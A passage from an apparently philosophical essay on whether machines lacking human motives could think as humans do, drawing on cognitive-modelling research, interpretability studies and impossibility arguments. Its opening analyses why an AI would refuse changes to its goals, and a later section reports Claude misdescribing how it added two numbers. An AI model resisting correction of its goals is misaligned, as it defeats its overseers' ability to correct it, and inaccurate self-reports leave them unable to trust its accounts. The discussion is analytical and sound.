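Suppose our machine cares only about cataloguing a library, and catalogues 1,000 books in a 24-hour day. If it came to love strawberries and gossip and spent three hours a day on them, it would catalogue 875. Its present goal gives no weight to enjoyment, so it would see the change only as a loss of 125 books a day. On Williams's view, it would then have no reason to accept the change. On Parfit's view, the enjoyment could give it a reason, but a machine that considered only its present goal would never act on that reason.

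Pettigrew also argues that people facing such choices should give some weight to the values they will have later. Suppose the change is worth −8 by the machine's present values and +20 by its later ones. If it weights both equally, the average is 6, so it should accept. But the arsonist could use the same calculation. If the altered agent enjoyed burning books enough, the original would have to agree to the alteration, which seems wrong. An agent therefore needs a better reason to count its later values than that it would be glad to have them.

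The argument for keeping one's goals also has exceptions. Bostrom noted that an agent might have a goal about its own values, such as becoming compassionate, or might change its goals to win others' trust. A machine that wanted people's trust could therefore have a reason to acquire some of their tastes. This would fit Turing's remark that friendliness between people and a machine is harder if the machine doesn't enjoy strawberries. The argument is also weaker if the machine's goals are unsettled. A student may go to university expecting it to change her, partly because she wants to find out what else is worth caring about.

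Most people who are curious about echolocation wouldn't agree to become bats permanently, but some might like to try it for an afternoon. A machine could do something similar by copying itself, giving the copy a love of strawberries and asking it for a report. For a simple taste, this would largely solve Paul's problem, because the copy is the kind of machine whose experience would be relevant. It would help less with a change of values, because the copy would probably recommend the change, as the vampires did, while the original would still want to finish its catalogue.

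## What "thinking as humans do" would have to mean

Even if a machine came to love strawberries, someone could deny that it thought as a human does. Premise 4 is that anything without human motives does not think as humans do. Whether that is true depends on how closely something's thinking must resemble a human's to count as "thinking as humans do."

Suppose a woman's brother asks her to lend him £500, and a machine has to make the same decision in her place. It could resemble her in six ways:

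1. **Answers.** It refuses whenever she would refuse.
2. **Errors and timing.** It forgets that he repaid the last loan, as she does, and hesitates for about as long.
3. **Representations.** It groups the loan with birthday presents more than with investments.
4. **Procedure.** It reaches its decision by the steps she takes, such as picturing Christmas dinner if she says no.
5. **Organisation of motives.** Its fear of a quarrel competes with its wish for a holiday, and the worry spoils its concentration all evening.
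6. **Felt experience.** Refusing him feels to the machine as it feels to her.

These standards run roughly from weakest to strongest, but meeting a later one doesn't guarantee meeting the earlier ones. A two-year-old, for example, has human motives and presumably human feelings, but would make a bad decision about the loan.

### The same answers

Researchers can test the first standard by putting people and a machine in the same situations and comparing their choices. Turing's game does this for conversation. A much larger attempt is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in Nature in 2025. They took 160 psychology experiments and wrote out what each participant saw and did. For one experiment, the text describes two slot machines, then records which one the participant chose each time and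 how many points she won. The collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices. They made Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers, to predict the choices but not the rest of the text.

The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest, scoring its predictions with the same penalty that developers use to train language models. Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, while the others gave it 56 or 57. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well after some changes to the experiments, such as when a game about spaceships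 was retold with magic carpets. It predicted answers to logic questions better than Llama did, although its training had included no experiments on logical reasoning.

Nothing suggests that Centaur wants the points, so a machine can apparently match many human answers without human motives. But most of these experiments test learning and simple decisions, where the instructions make the participant's motive plain. None of them involved a decision like whether to forgive a sister, so they mainly test thinking in which missing motives would matter least.

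Predicting someone's next choice is also different from making a whole series of choices as she would. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used a game in which one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, with the rates swapping after 50 turns. If a player changes machines once in 100 turns, the rule "she will do what she did last time" predicts 98 of her last 99 choices correctly, but a player who followed that rule would never change machines.

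Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Llama did, but when it played on its own, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Namazova and colleagues also tested it on a game in which people explore more when they have more turns left, and it didn't reproduce this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people in the same game and earned similar scores. The two research groups used different measures, and a player can score about as well as people without adjusting to the number of turns left.

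### Always press J

Centaur also sometimes failed to follow instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four experiments with an instruction to always output the letter J. A person given that instruction would presumably press J. Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices, and did so better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Even when Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of past choices, it still outperformed those models on two tasks. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns and doesn't truly understand instructions.

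The J test is weaker evidence against Centaur than it sounds, because the text after the order still showed participants pressing other keys. Someone watching them would soon conclude they were ignoring the order, and would stop predicting J. A fairer test would give Centaur the order with no record of anyone's choices. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent.

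Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the charge on smaller models trained on the same data. They scored each model so that 1 meant it had lost none of its accuracy and 0 meant it did no better than guessing. Removing the instructions lowered the average score only to 0.84. Replacing the details of what participants saw and were told with vague phrases, so that "a small white triangle" became "a shape", lowered it to −0.12. With only minimal instructions and the past choices left, it was −0.26. These smaller models therefore depended heavily on the details of each experiment, but this doesn't establish whether Centaur did too.

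Oh and Gobet use their models to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable at all, so that psychologists can see how much their own theories fail to predict. They don't claim that the models explain how anyone thinks. *Not Even Wrong (2025)* more bluntly criticises Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition".

### The same errors and timing

A calculator gives the same answer to 17 × 24 as a careful accountant, but it never forgets to carry the 1. The second standard requires a machine to be wrong where people are wrong and to find the same things hard. As Science (2025) reported, critics objected that Centaur remembers too much and responds too fast. According to the blog post *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas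 people commonly manage about seven, and that a suitable prompt could get it to give response times of one millisecond.

A memory can exceed the usual human limit and still work in a human way. Around 1980, psychologists trained an American student, a keen runner, until he could recall about 80 digits. He turned groups of digits into running times, and his memory for letters stayed ordinary. Centaur has the list in the text it is processing, so it needs no such trick.

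Centaur comes closer to human timing in another respect, because its uncertainty helps predict how long people take to respond. People usually take longer when they are less sure what to choose. In *Centaur*, an earlier version of the Nature paper, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) measured how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the options. A split of 50–50 gives an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a split of 90–10 gives about 0.47, so a person should respond faster in the second case. Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in nearly four million human response times, against 40 per cent for Llama's and 38 per cent for that of the specialised models. Centaur doesn't itself slow down over hard choices, but its uncertainty seems to reflect which choices people find hard.

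Newer assistants are in some ways moving away from this standard. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had only learned to predict text with versions developers had trained further as assistants, for step-by-step reasoning or to handle images. The comparison used a larger collection of experiments with 208,021 participants. The further training nearly always made a model worse at predicting people. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap between the two versions grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, though the text predictors kept improving. The differences are small, and the comparison covers only models whose makers publish them, so the strongest commercial systems might differ.

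The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason correctly overwrites the shortcuts and biases it picked up from people. If so, developers remove human-like errors and could presumably choose to leave them in. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans? (2026)* supports this. Training a model on answers people *prefer* didn't by itself make its answers more human-like, but training it on answers people had *written* made its answers harder to tell from human ones.

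A lack of motives may still make it harder for a machine to think as humans do, because some human errors come from motives. A bored participant gets careless, and someone who has defended an answer in public is slow to give it up. A model can learn to reproduce these errors if it is trained on enough records of them. But it may fail to reproduce them in a situation that is boring in a new way, whereas a machine that got bored wouldn't need the records.

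### The same representations

Researchers can compare how people and models sort the world by showing them three things, such as a tablet, a fox and a vent, and asking which is the odd one out. With enough answers, they can draw a kind of map that places similar things close together. In a 2025 study in Nature Machine Intelligence, Changde Du and colleagues did this for 1,854 objects, using 4.7 million answers from language models, including one that could process images. The models' maps had 66 dimensions, many of which people could easily interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food. The maps grouped objects much as maps made from people's answers do, and partly matched activity in regions of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

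This creates a difficulty for Watanabe's claim that people need values to find a robin more like a sparrow than a brick. A language model can make the same judgment without having any obvious stake in birds, presumably because people's values have already shaped the text it learned from. But the match gets worse in the details. Chen Shani and colleagues, also in 2025, found that language models form roughly the same broad categories as people but capture much less well how typical something is of its category. People think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and the models' representations reflected such differences only weakly. (Another study that year found the poorest match for what people know by sensing and moving, as Dreyfus would have expected.)

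Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the brain more directly, using scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in either the magic carpet game or an abstract version of it. Neither version was in Centaur's training data. Centaur's activations predicted this brain activity better than Llama's did, although Centaur wasn't trained on brain scans. This is evidence of some shared structure, but not evidence that the two systems represent the game in the same way. One thing can predict another without working the same way, as a weather forecast predicts how many people will carry umbrellas.

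A model doesn't seem to need human motives to organize objects in broadly the way people do. Those motives could matter more for things that people sort by how they feel about them. A woman may group her brother's request with a parking fine because both make her stomach turn, and a model might not learn this grouping if nobody had written about it.

### The same procedure

Two systems can make the same choices by different steps. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, give an example from research on how people learn which response earns a reward. When there are only two or three pictures to learn about, gradually updating the value of each response produces the same behaviour as remembering the last few results and forming habits. The two explanations predict different behaviour only when there are too many pictures for people to hold in mind. Researchers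 who want to identify which procedure a system uses therefore need harder tasks, or a way to look inside the system.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a simplified copy of the network whose parts were easier to interpret, then checked their account by changing some of the activity in the original network to see how its answers changed. They found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the total at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

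When researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said that it had added the 6 and the 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. People explain addition this way in the text Claude learned from, but the researchers found that the network had used a different method.

The fourth standard has to accept any procedure within the human range, because people add 36 and 59 in different ways. Many would add 36 and 60 and take away 1, and children trained on the abacus may picture beads moving. Claude's two processes probably fall outside that range for a sum this easy, though people do estimate totals and check last digits.

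Claude's mistaken explanation isn't clearly inhuman either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, the shoppers talked about quality, and none mentioned the pair's position. Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain their own choices using common beliefs about why people choose things. Claude seems to have done much the same with a common belief about how people add.

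Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on something like this standard when they argue that similar answers conceal different ways of reaching them. They divide human judgment into seven stages, from taking in a scene to weighing values, and describe a language model as taking a random walk from one word to the next. But that description would be equally true of Claude if it did carry the 1, so it can't tell us which procedure the network uses. (Many newer models write out their working before they answer, which looks more like a person with a pencil. Researchers would still have to check whether the written steps are the ones that produce the answer.)

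No one needs hunger or a family to add 36 and 59. Deciding about the loan is different, because the woman decides partly by imagining her brother's face and noticing her dread, so the dread is one of the steps in her thinking. A machine that only calculated how likely a quarrel was might reach the same decision, but it would have replaced that step with another. Premise 4 therefore starts to look plausible at this standard for some thoughts but not for others.

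### The same motives and the same feelings

To meet the fifth standard, a machine would need motives that affect one another as human ones do. Hunger would have to make other rewards less attractive, and disgrace would have to interfere with doing a crossword. Researchers could test this by changing one motive and seeing whether the effects spread as they do in people. A model's statements about its desires would be weak evidence, for the same reasons that a chatbot's claim to want strawberries is.

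If "thinking as humans do" means having human motives, a machine without them fails by definition. Premise 4 is then true but useless. The argument reduces to the claim that machines will never have human motives because they don't have them and nobody will supply them. It gives no reason to expect any further difference in how they think.

The sixth standard has no agreed test, because nobody knows how to check whether a machine feels anything, or what it feels. It is also unclear how closely feeling is related to human motives, since a machine might have either without the other.

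People may not meet a strict version of this standard. In 1880 the English scientist Francis Galton asked people to picture that morning's breakfast table. Some described an image almost as bright as the real thing, while others had no image at all and thought the "mind's eye" was only a figure of speech. Researchers now call the lack of mental images aphantasia. People who have it remember breakfast, plan holidays and write novels, so having the same inner experience as most people can't be a condition of thinking as humans do. Requiring only that a machine feel *something* may be a reasonable condition for thinking, but it isn't specific to human thinking.

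### Which humans?

All six standards compare machines with "people", and people differ. In *Which Humans?*, Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues compared GPT's answers to a large international survey of values with answers from people in dozens of countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of about −0.7). Shibani Santurkar and colleagues also found differences within the United States. Models trained only to predict text tended to answer more like people with lower incomes, while versions trained on human ratings answered more like liberal and well-educated people.

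Centaur has a similar bias. Its makers acknowledge that most of their data come from people in rich Western countries. If it matched those participants perfectly but failed to match Tzeltal speakers in Tenejapa, it would be odd to conclude that it didn't think as humans do, because a Dutch participant might also fail to match them.

A fairer test would be whether the machine differs from every human group by more than the two most different groups differ from each other. If those two groups are 10 points apart on some scale, a machine 4 points from the nearest group falls within the range of human variation, even if it is 12 points from Americans. This test makes the lower standards easier to meet. It also means that a difference between a model and some American students isn't enough to show that the model differs from humans in general.

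However, a machine can match many groups without resembling any one person. It might take large risks in one experiment and save cautiously in the next, and still get the average right in both. Oh and Gobet point out that these collections of experiments never follow the same individual across experiments, so they can't show whether a machine is doing this. Binz and colleagues tried telling models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any available diagnosis and questionnaire answers. It made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's choices. To think as humans do, a machine would at least have to behave like a single person across experiments, and nobody has tested whether Centaur does.

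### People who lack a motive

Premise 4 can mean that something can't think as humans do if it lacks even one common human motive, or only if it lacks all of them. People who lack one of these motives are strong evidence against the first reading.

A few people are born unable to feel pain. Geneticists studying the condition in northern Pakistan heard of a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals for an audience. He died before he turned fourteen, after jumping off a roof. The absence of pain, one of the strongest motives, affected what he chose to do, but his wish to impress people is easy to recognise.

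In 2006, the French neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested whether being unable to feel pain affects how people think. Their patients knew as well as anyone else how painful various injuries are, and could recognise pain in faces about as well. When they watched videos of accidents without seeing or hearing the victim react, they gave lower and more variable ratings of the pain than other people did. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings. Lacking pain therefore changed their thinking in one area, as premise 1 would predict, though most of them could partly make up for it by other means, and nobody would say that this change means they don't think as humans do.

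Sexual desire is another example. In a British survey of more than 18,000 people, which the psychologist Anthony Bogaert analysed in 2004, about 1 per cent said that they had never felt sexually attracted to anyone. Some of them do have a sex drive, so the share without desire is probably lower. Many people who feel no sexual attraction fall in love and marry. They may find parts of other people's behaviour baffling, as most people do.

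Laura Bridgman, an American born in 1829, lost her sight and hearing at two, along with most of her sense of smell and taste. A teacher in Boston stuck raised labels on spoons and keys until she understood that the labels stood for the objects, and she later wrote letters and kept a journal. Like Helen Keller, she learned language with very little sensory contact with the world, but she still wanted company.

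One reply is that each of these people lacks only one human motive, while the machine in premise 2 lacks them all. This is the second reading, and it is much harder to refute. But its defender has to say how many motives someone could lose and still think as humans do. If someone without pain thinks as humans do, then someone without pain or sexual desire probably does too, and it is hard to name the motive whose removal would make the difference. That doesn't prove that all of them could be removed, just as the difficulty of naming the hair whose loss makes a man bald doesn't prove that no man is bald.

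Some patients have lost nearly all their motives at once. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described people with damage deep in the brain who could spend hours doing nothing when left alone. They weren't unhappy or bored, and they said their minds were empty. But they could answer questions and do tasks when someone prompted them, and their intelligence seemed largely intact. Their condition was more extreme than that of the patient in the Edge essay who couldn't choose a pen.

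These patients suggest that motives matter more for starting human thought than for making it possible. Without motives, a person may still reason as humans do when asked, but have no train of thought of her own. A language model is in a roughly similar position, since it produces nothing until it gets a prompt. If "thinking as humans do" includes lying awake worrying about a brother's loan when nobody has mentioned it, a machine without motives would lack a large part of human thinking.

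Yet these patients had decades of ordinary motives before their injuries, and their skills and habits date from that time. To test the second reading properly, we would need someone who had never had any motives. A baby who never wanted milk or company would hardly survive without constant medical care, and would probably learn very little. So human cases can't show whether a mind could come to think as humans do without ever having wanted anything.

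### The Airbus and the eagle

Everett's comparison of computers to an Airbus and people to an eagle relies on something like the fourth or fifth standard. By the first standard, the Airbus does very well, since it flies from place to place faster than the eagle. It fails if it has to stay up the way an eagle does or fly for the same reasons.

An Airbus and an eagle still have more in common than he allows. Their wings both produce lift by pushing air downwards, and both stall if they tilt too steeply, so an engineer who understands one knows a good deal about the other. Some aircraft also fly more like eagles. In 2018 Gautam Reddy and colleagues reported that a glider with a two-metre wingspan had learned to climb by circling in rising warm air, as soaring birds do. They trained it with a reward for finding air that lifted it. From the results, they suggested which sensations birds might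 use to navigate the same currents.

The glider lacks the eagle's interest in rabbits, but it shares part of the eagle's procedure, and the researchers could learn something about birds from it. Everett's comparison therefore doesn't show that a machine needs an animal's motives to do what the animal does in a similar way. The Airbus also does the eagle's job, but it climbs by burning kerosene, so doing the same job isn't enough to count as doing it similarly.

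Procedures that give the same answers in familiar cases can give different answers in strange ones, so a machine could match people on ordinary questions and still differ from them elsewhere. A company that has checked a model's answers against customers' answers to 500 ordinary questions can probably trust it on the next ordinary one. It has much less reason to trust the model about how people would behave in a famine, when hunger would dominate their decisions.

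The difference also matters when someone cares about the thinking itself and not only what it produces. A falconer wouldn't accept a drone in place of a bird, even if it caught more rabbits. The brother who got his £500 might want to know whether his sister had worried about him or had just calculated that he would pay it back.

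## Whether "never" can be supported

Perhaps no current machine worries about a loan the way a sister does, but it doesn't follow that none ever will. "Never" includes machines that nobody has thought of yet, and people who use the word are often making a narrower claim.

People who say machines will never think as humans do might mean that it is impossible in principle, however the machines are built. That claim needs something close to a proof. They might mean only that present methods won't produce such a machine. Evidence about present methods can support "not yet", but it can't support "never" unless someone also shows that no other method would work. Or they might mean that engineers could build such a machine but never will, because nobody would have a use for it. That is a forecast about what people will choose to do, and it would be wrong if anyone ever built one.

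Few writers claim that "never" holds in principle. Stewart (2024) does in *The human biological advantage over AI*. He argues that a central nervous system has to be grown and cannot be manufactured or simulated, so no AI will ever feel fear or love throughout its body, although AI may surpass people at almost everything else. He emphasises that evolution took more than three billion years to produce us, but a thing with a long history can sometimes be made quickly. Most natural diamonds are over a billion years old, yet laboratories now grow diamonds in weeks. Stewart's view also seems to allow that a machine could have these feelings if its nervous system were grown in a laboratory, unless he would refuse to call the result a machine.

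Everett's claim is about present methods. He ends his essay by saying that "one ought never to say what science cannot do", and that AI may become less artificial by recreating bodies, emotions, social roles and values. Dreyfus aimed his argument at digital computers and allowed that it might not apply to an artificial body with sufficiently human-like parts. Turing's remark that it would be idiotic to make a machine enjoy strawberries is about what builders should attempt. Headlines often make stronger claims than their articles. One heading in BBC Science Focus' *Wild ideas in science* says that AI "can never imitate human thought", while the text says only that the gap between AI and people "will likely always be there".

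### A proof about learning

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most rigorous argument for anything like "never" in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought may be a kind of computation, and therefore that a machine could in principle think as humans do. But they argue that nobody could find the right program by learning it from human behaviour, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time. Their argument doesn't appeal to human experiences such as hunger or family life.

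Dr Ingenia is an imaginary engineer who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples that each pair a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. Ingenia may use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet, and some program that behaves as people do is guaranteed to exist.

The standard for the program is also very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and people might choose any of 10 in a given situation. A program that chose at random would behave like a human 1 per cent of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat this by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become more complicated. If a situation takes 1,000 digits to describe, a success rate of 1.1 per cent might be enough. The learning method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

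Van Rooij and colleagues say that this task is still intractable, which roughly means the time it takes grows far too fast as the situations get longer. A method that needs n² steps for a situation of n digits takes 10,000 steps when n is 100. One that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰, which would take a computer 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

Their proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples that each consist of a string of digits followed by one more digit, which is 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts the last digit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. This sounds easy because the two cases are so different, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is intractable. (His result, like most of this kind, depends on the assumption that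 certain well-known problems have no fast solution. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.)

Suppose Ingenia had a fast way to learn human behaviour. Ingenia could give this method the puzzle's examples, treating each string as a situation and the last digit as the behaviour, and test the resulting program on 10,000 new examples. If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that beats chance, perhaps by getting 5,600 right. If no program beats chance, whatever the method finds will get about 5,000 right. By repeating this a few times and keeping the best score, Ingenia could solve the puzzle quickly. But the puzzle has no fast solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method can't exist.

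They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like in easy tests but goes wrong in a vast number of situations. They say that anyone who finds a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough.

### Whose behaviour the proof describes

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the argument starts with examples of human behaviour, but its proof allows examples from any source that a fast program could imitate, including sources that resemble nothing people do. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail at the puzzle. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a method could exploit. For instance, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves.

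Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would rule out things that machines already do. If we replace "behaviour" with "label" throughout, the mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine could learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A neural network learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even show that a machine couldn't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

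Van Rooij and colleagues' own assumptions create a similar difficulty. They assume that there is a program that behaves as people do. A learning method that ignored its examples and printed that program would therefore succeed at once. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but that doesn't prove that none exists. The proof avoids this difficulty only by requiring a single method to work on every possible source of examples, whereas Ingenia only needed one that worked on people.

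Someone could try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that is as hard to learn as the puzzle. With a pencil and paper, a person can carry out complicated procedures, such as encoding a message with a secret key. No machine could learn to predict the coded message from examples that left out the key. Guerzhoy replies that leaving out the key makes the task unnatural. People can't hold many steps in their heads, so they write them down, and a machine that saw the written steps might learn the task much more easily. One could add that another person, who does think as a human does, couldn't predict the message without the key either.

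Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour. Every learning method favours some patterns over others, and the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suited photographs. Nobody has proved whether a design suited to human behaviour exists.

Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, predicted the choices of people outside its training data much better than chance, but this doesn't settle the matter. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that a machine could learn very simple situations, and choosing between two slot machines is simple. Their theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complicated without limit. It doesn't establish whether the difficulty would start with everyday situations, such as a dinner party, or only with situations far more complicated than anyone ever faces. So even a repaired version of the theorem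 would need a further argument to show that it applies to human life.

### Too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue more broadly that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons, whether or not it learns. Saba (2022), in a review of the book, called this perhaps the strongest argument ever made against such an AI. Landgrebe and Smith kept the argument in their second edition.

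Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument in steps. The human brain is a complex system. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the brain, and that requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. But no mathematics can predict a complex system well enough, so the software is impossible.

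Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean something like the weather or a conversation. What such a system does next depends on much more of its past than the last step or two, and averaging over many cases loses information that matters. They also say that errors in an approximate model grow exponentially. An error that starts at one part in a billion and doubles every minute will be as large as the quantity being modeled in half an hour.

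Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, replies that they have shown only that no *known* mathematics can do this, not that no mathematics could. Turing proved an impossibility of the stronger kind in 1936, when he showed that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof, but cite eminent physicists who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever arrive. In an announcement of the book, University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says it would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." That may be a sensible attitude, but it doesn't show that such mathematics is impossible, since hunter-gatherers couldn't have foreseen calculus.

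Rapaport also doubts that a machine would need such an accurate model. People drive cars with a very rough idea of what other drivers will do, and they sometimes crash. A machine that drove as people do would only need to be about as good as they are, with no mathematical guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith give turbulence as a simple example of a complex system that nobody can calculate exactly, but engineers were able to design a working Airbus without calculating it exactly.

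The argument seems to confuse predicting a particular person with behaving like a person. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a given afternoon three months from now, because small errors grow too quickly. But it can still produce realistic weather, including rainy afternoons in Leeds. Similarly, an emulation of a woman's brain might soon begin to make different choices from hers. That would be a failure if the engineers wanted to know what she would do next. It wouldn't show that the emulation had stopped thinking as humans do, since identical twins also make different choices and both still think as humans do.

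Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a small error might sometimes turn believable behaviour into nonsense. That could well happen, but to support "never" they would have to show that it must happen. Cell loss, fatigue and caffeine also disturb real brains, which mostly keep working.

### A simulated childhood

Suppose engineers copy the brain and body of a newborn girl into a program that reproduces what every cell does. She lives in a simulated home, where her adoptive parents visit her through headsets, feed her simulated milk and sit with her when she is ill. She gets hungry when her simulated blood sugar falls. She learns to talk because she wants her mother to answer. Thirty years later, she lies awake worrying about whether to lend money to her brother, whom the engineers simulated in the same way.

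This is a very long way off in practice. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what happens inside each cell. But the example is still a good test of the claim that machines could never think as humans do, even in principle, because it includes everything a machine is supposed to lack, such as needs, a body and an upbringing. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem wouldn't rule it out even if Guerzhoy were wrong, because the engineers copied a brain instead of learning a program from records of behaviour.

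If the simulation works, the woman gives human answers, makes human mistakes and reaches her decisions by human steps, and worry about her brother makes it hard for her to concentrate at work. Of the six standards for thinking as humans do, the only one still in doubt is whether she feels anything.

A functionalist would say that she thinks and wants as other people do, because her states have the same causes and effects as theirs. Searle would disagree. In 1980 he imagined sitting in a locked room and following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. The instructions let him answer written questions from people outside as well as a native speaker could, although he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He thought a computer running a program was in the same position. Even if the program simulated a Chinese speaker's neurons, Searle said, the man in the room could do the same job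 by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulated mind to understand anything than to expect a simulated storm to make anyone wet.

Rapaport argues that some simulations produce the real thing, especially simulations of information processing. A laptop that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. The disagreement is therefore about whether thinking is more like adding or raining. No test of the simulated woman's behaviour could settle this, because both sides make the same predictions about it.

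Anyone who accepts the argument in section one has to choose between these views. On the functionalist view, the simulated woman is a machine that thinks as humans do, so "never" is wrong in principle. On Searle's view, she doesn't think, because she is a program, not because her makers left out hunger or a family. Someone could reply that simulated hunger isn't real hunger, so she lacks human motives, and the enactive school would probably agree. But this is an objection to simulation itself, and Dreyfus's and Tomasello's claims about how needs and upbringing shape thought don't strengthen it.

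Searle doesn't support "never" for every machine either. He thought that the brain is a biological machine, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers could think. His argument rules out only machines that are supposed to think simply because they run the right program. To rule out the rest, someone would have to show that nobody could ever build an artificial body with a metabolism and a brain that worked like ours. Seth argues that ordinary computer chips are the wrong material for this, but that is a reason to try another material.

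### Whether anyone would bother

The claim about builders avoids all these difficulties because it accepts that such a machine is possible. Most engineers want machines that do useful work, and hunger or a fear of disgrace would usually interfere with that work. Rapaport reports that someone overheard John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, say that he cared about intelligence and not biology.

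David Silver, who led the team behind the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, also want to rely less on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a machine that learns only from people will struggle to go beyond what people already know. A machine trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, for instance, might have explained physical events in terms of spirits. Silver and Sutton would rather have machines learn mainly from the results of their own actions. A health assistant could get its reward from measurements such as a user's resting heart rate or hours of sleep.

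The assistant would gain experience only in the sense of data, so it would have a reason to learn which exercises help its user sleep, but no reason to want to exercise or sleep itself. If most machines come to learn this way, they may also pick up fewer motives from human writing, which would make premise 3 more plausible than it is for today's chatbots.

Researchers who study how machines understand other minds disagree about how human-like those machines should be. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), who edited the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026*, suggest that human-like social intelligence perhaps shouldn't be the ultimate goal for engineers, and that avoiding it might prevent some harm. But they also observe that trust, reputation, the risk of ostracism and the knowledge of death shape how people reason about one another, and they aren't sure that engineers could copy the skill without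 copying some of those pressures. If engineers can't, a company that only wanted a tactful machine would have a commercial reason to give it something like a fear of rejection.

Companions are the most obvious product in which human needs might be useful. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner, stopped it from having erotic conversations, and many users reacted as if someone close to them had changed or died. People will evidently pay for a machine that seems to want their company. But the seller has little reason to make that desire real, because a companion with needs of its own might get bored with a user's stories or prefer another user. Engineers would give it real needs only if users could detect the pretence, or cared about it even when they couldn't, like the widower who wants someone to enjoy his strawberries with.

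Scientists have a better reason. A psychologist who wants to know how a crowd would behave in a famine can't starve people to find out, and Centaur's records of people playing games for points won't help much. She might learn more from simulated people whose hunger interferes with everything else they do. Curiosity and a modest budget have already been enough for Yoshida and Man to build very simple agents that get hungry and share food, and for Beaudoin and Sloman to design their nursemaid for studying how a mind handles competing motives.

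"Never" also covers a very long time. Suppose it becomes possible to build a machine with a full set of human motives, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone builds one. The chance that nobody has built one after 300 years is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Governments could lower the yearly chance by banning such machines, perhaps for the reasons Bryson gives against building machines that suffer, but the ban would have to work everywhere and never lapse. It is much easier to believe that such machines will be rare than that nobody will ever build one.

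### What happened to earlier forecasts

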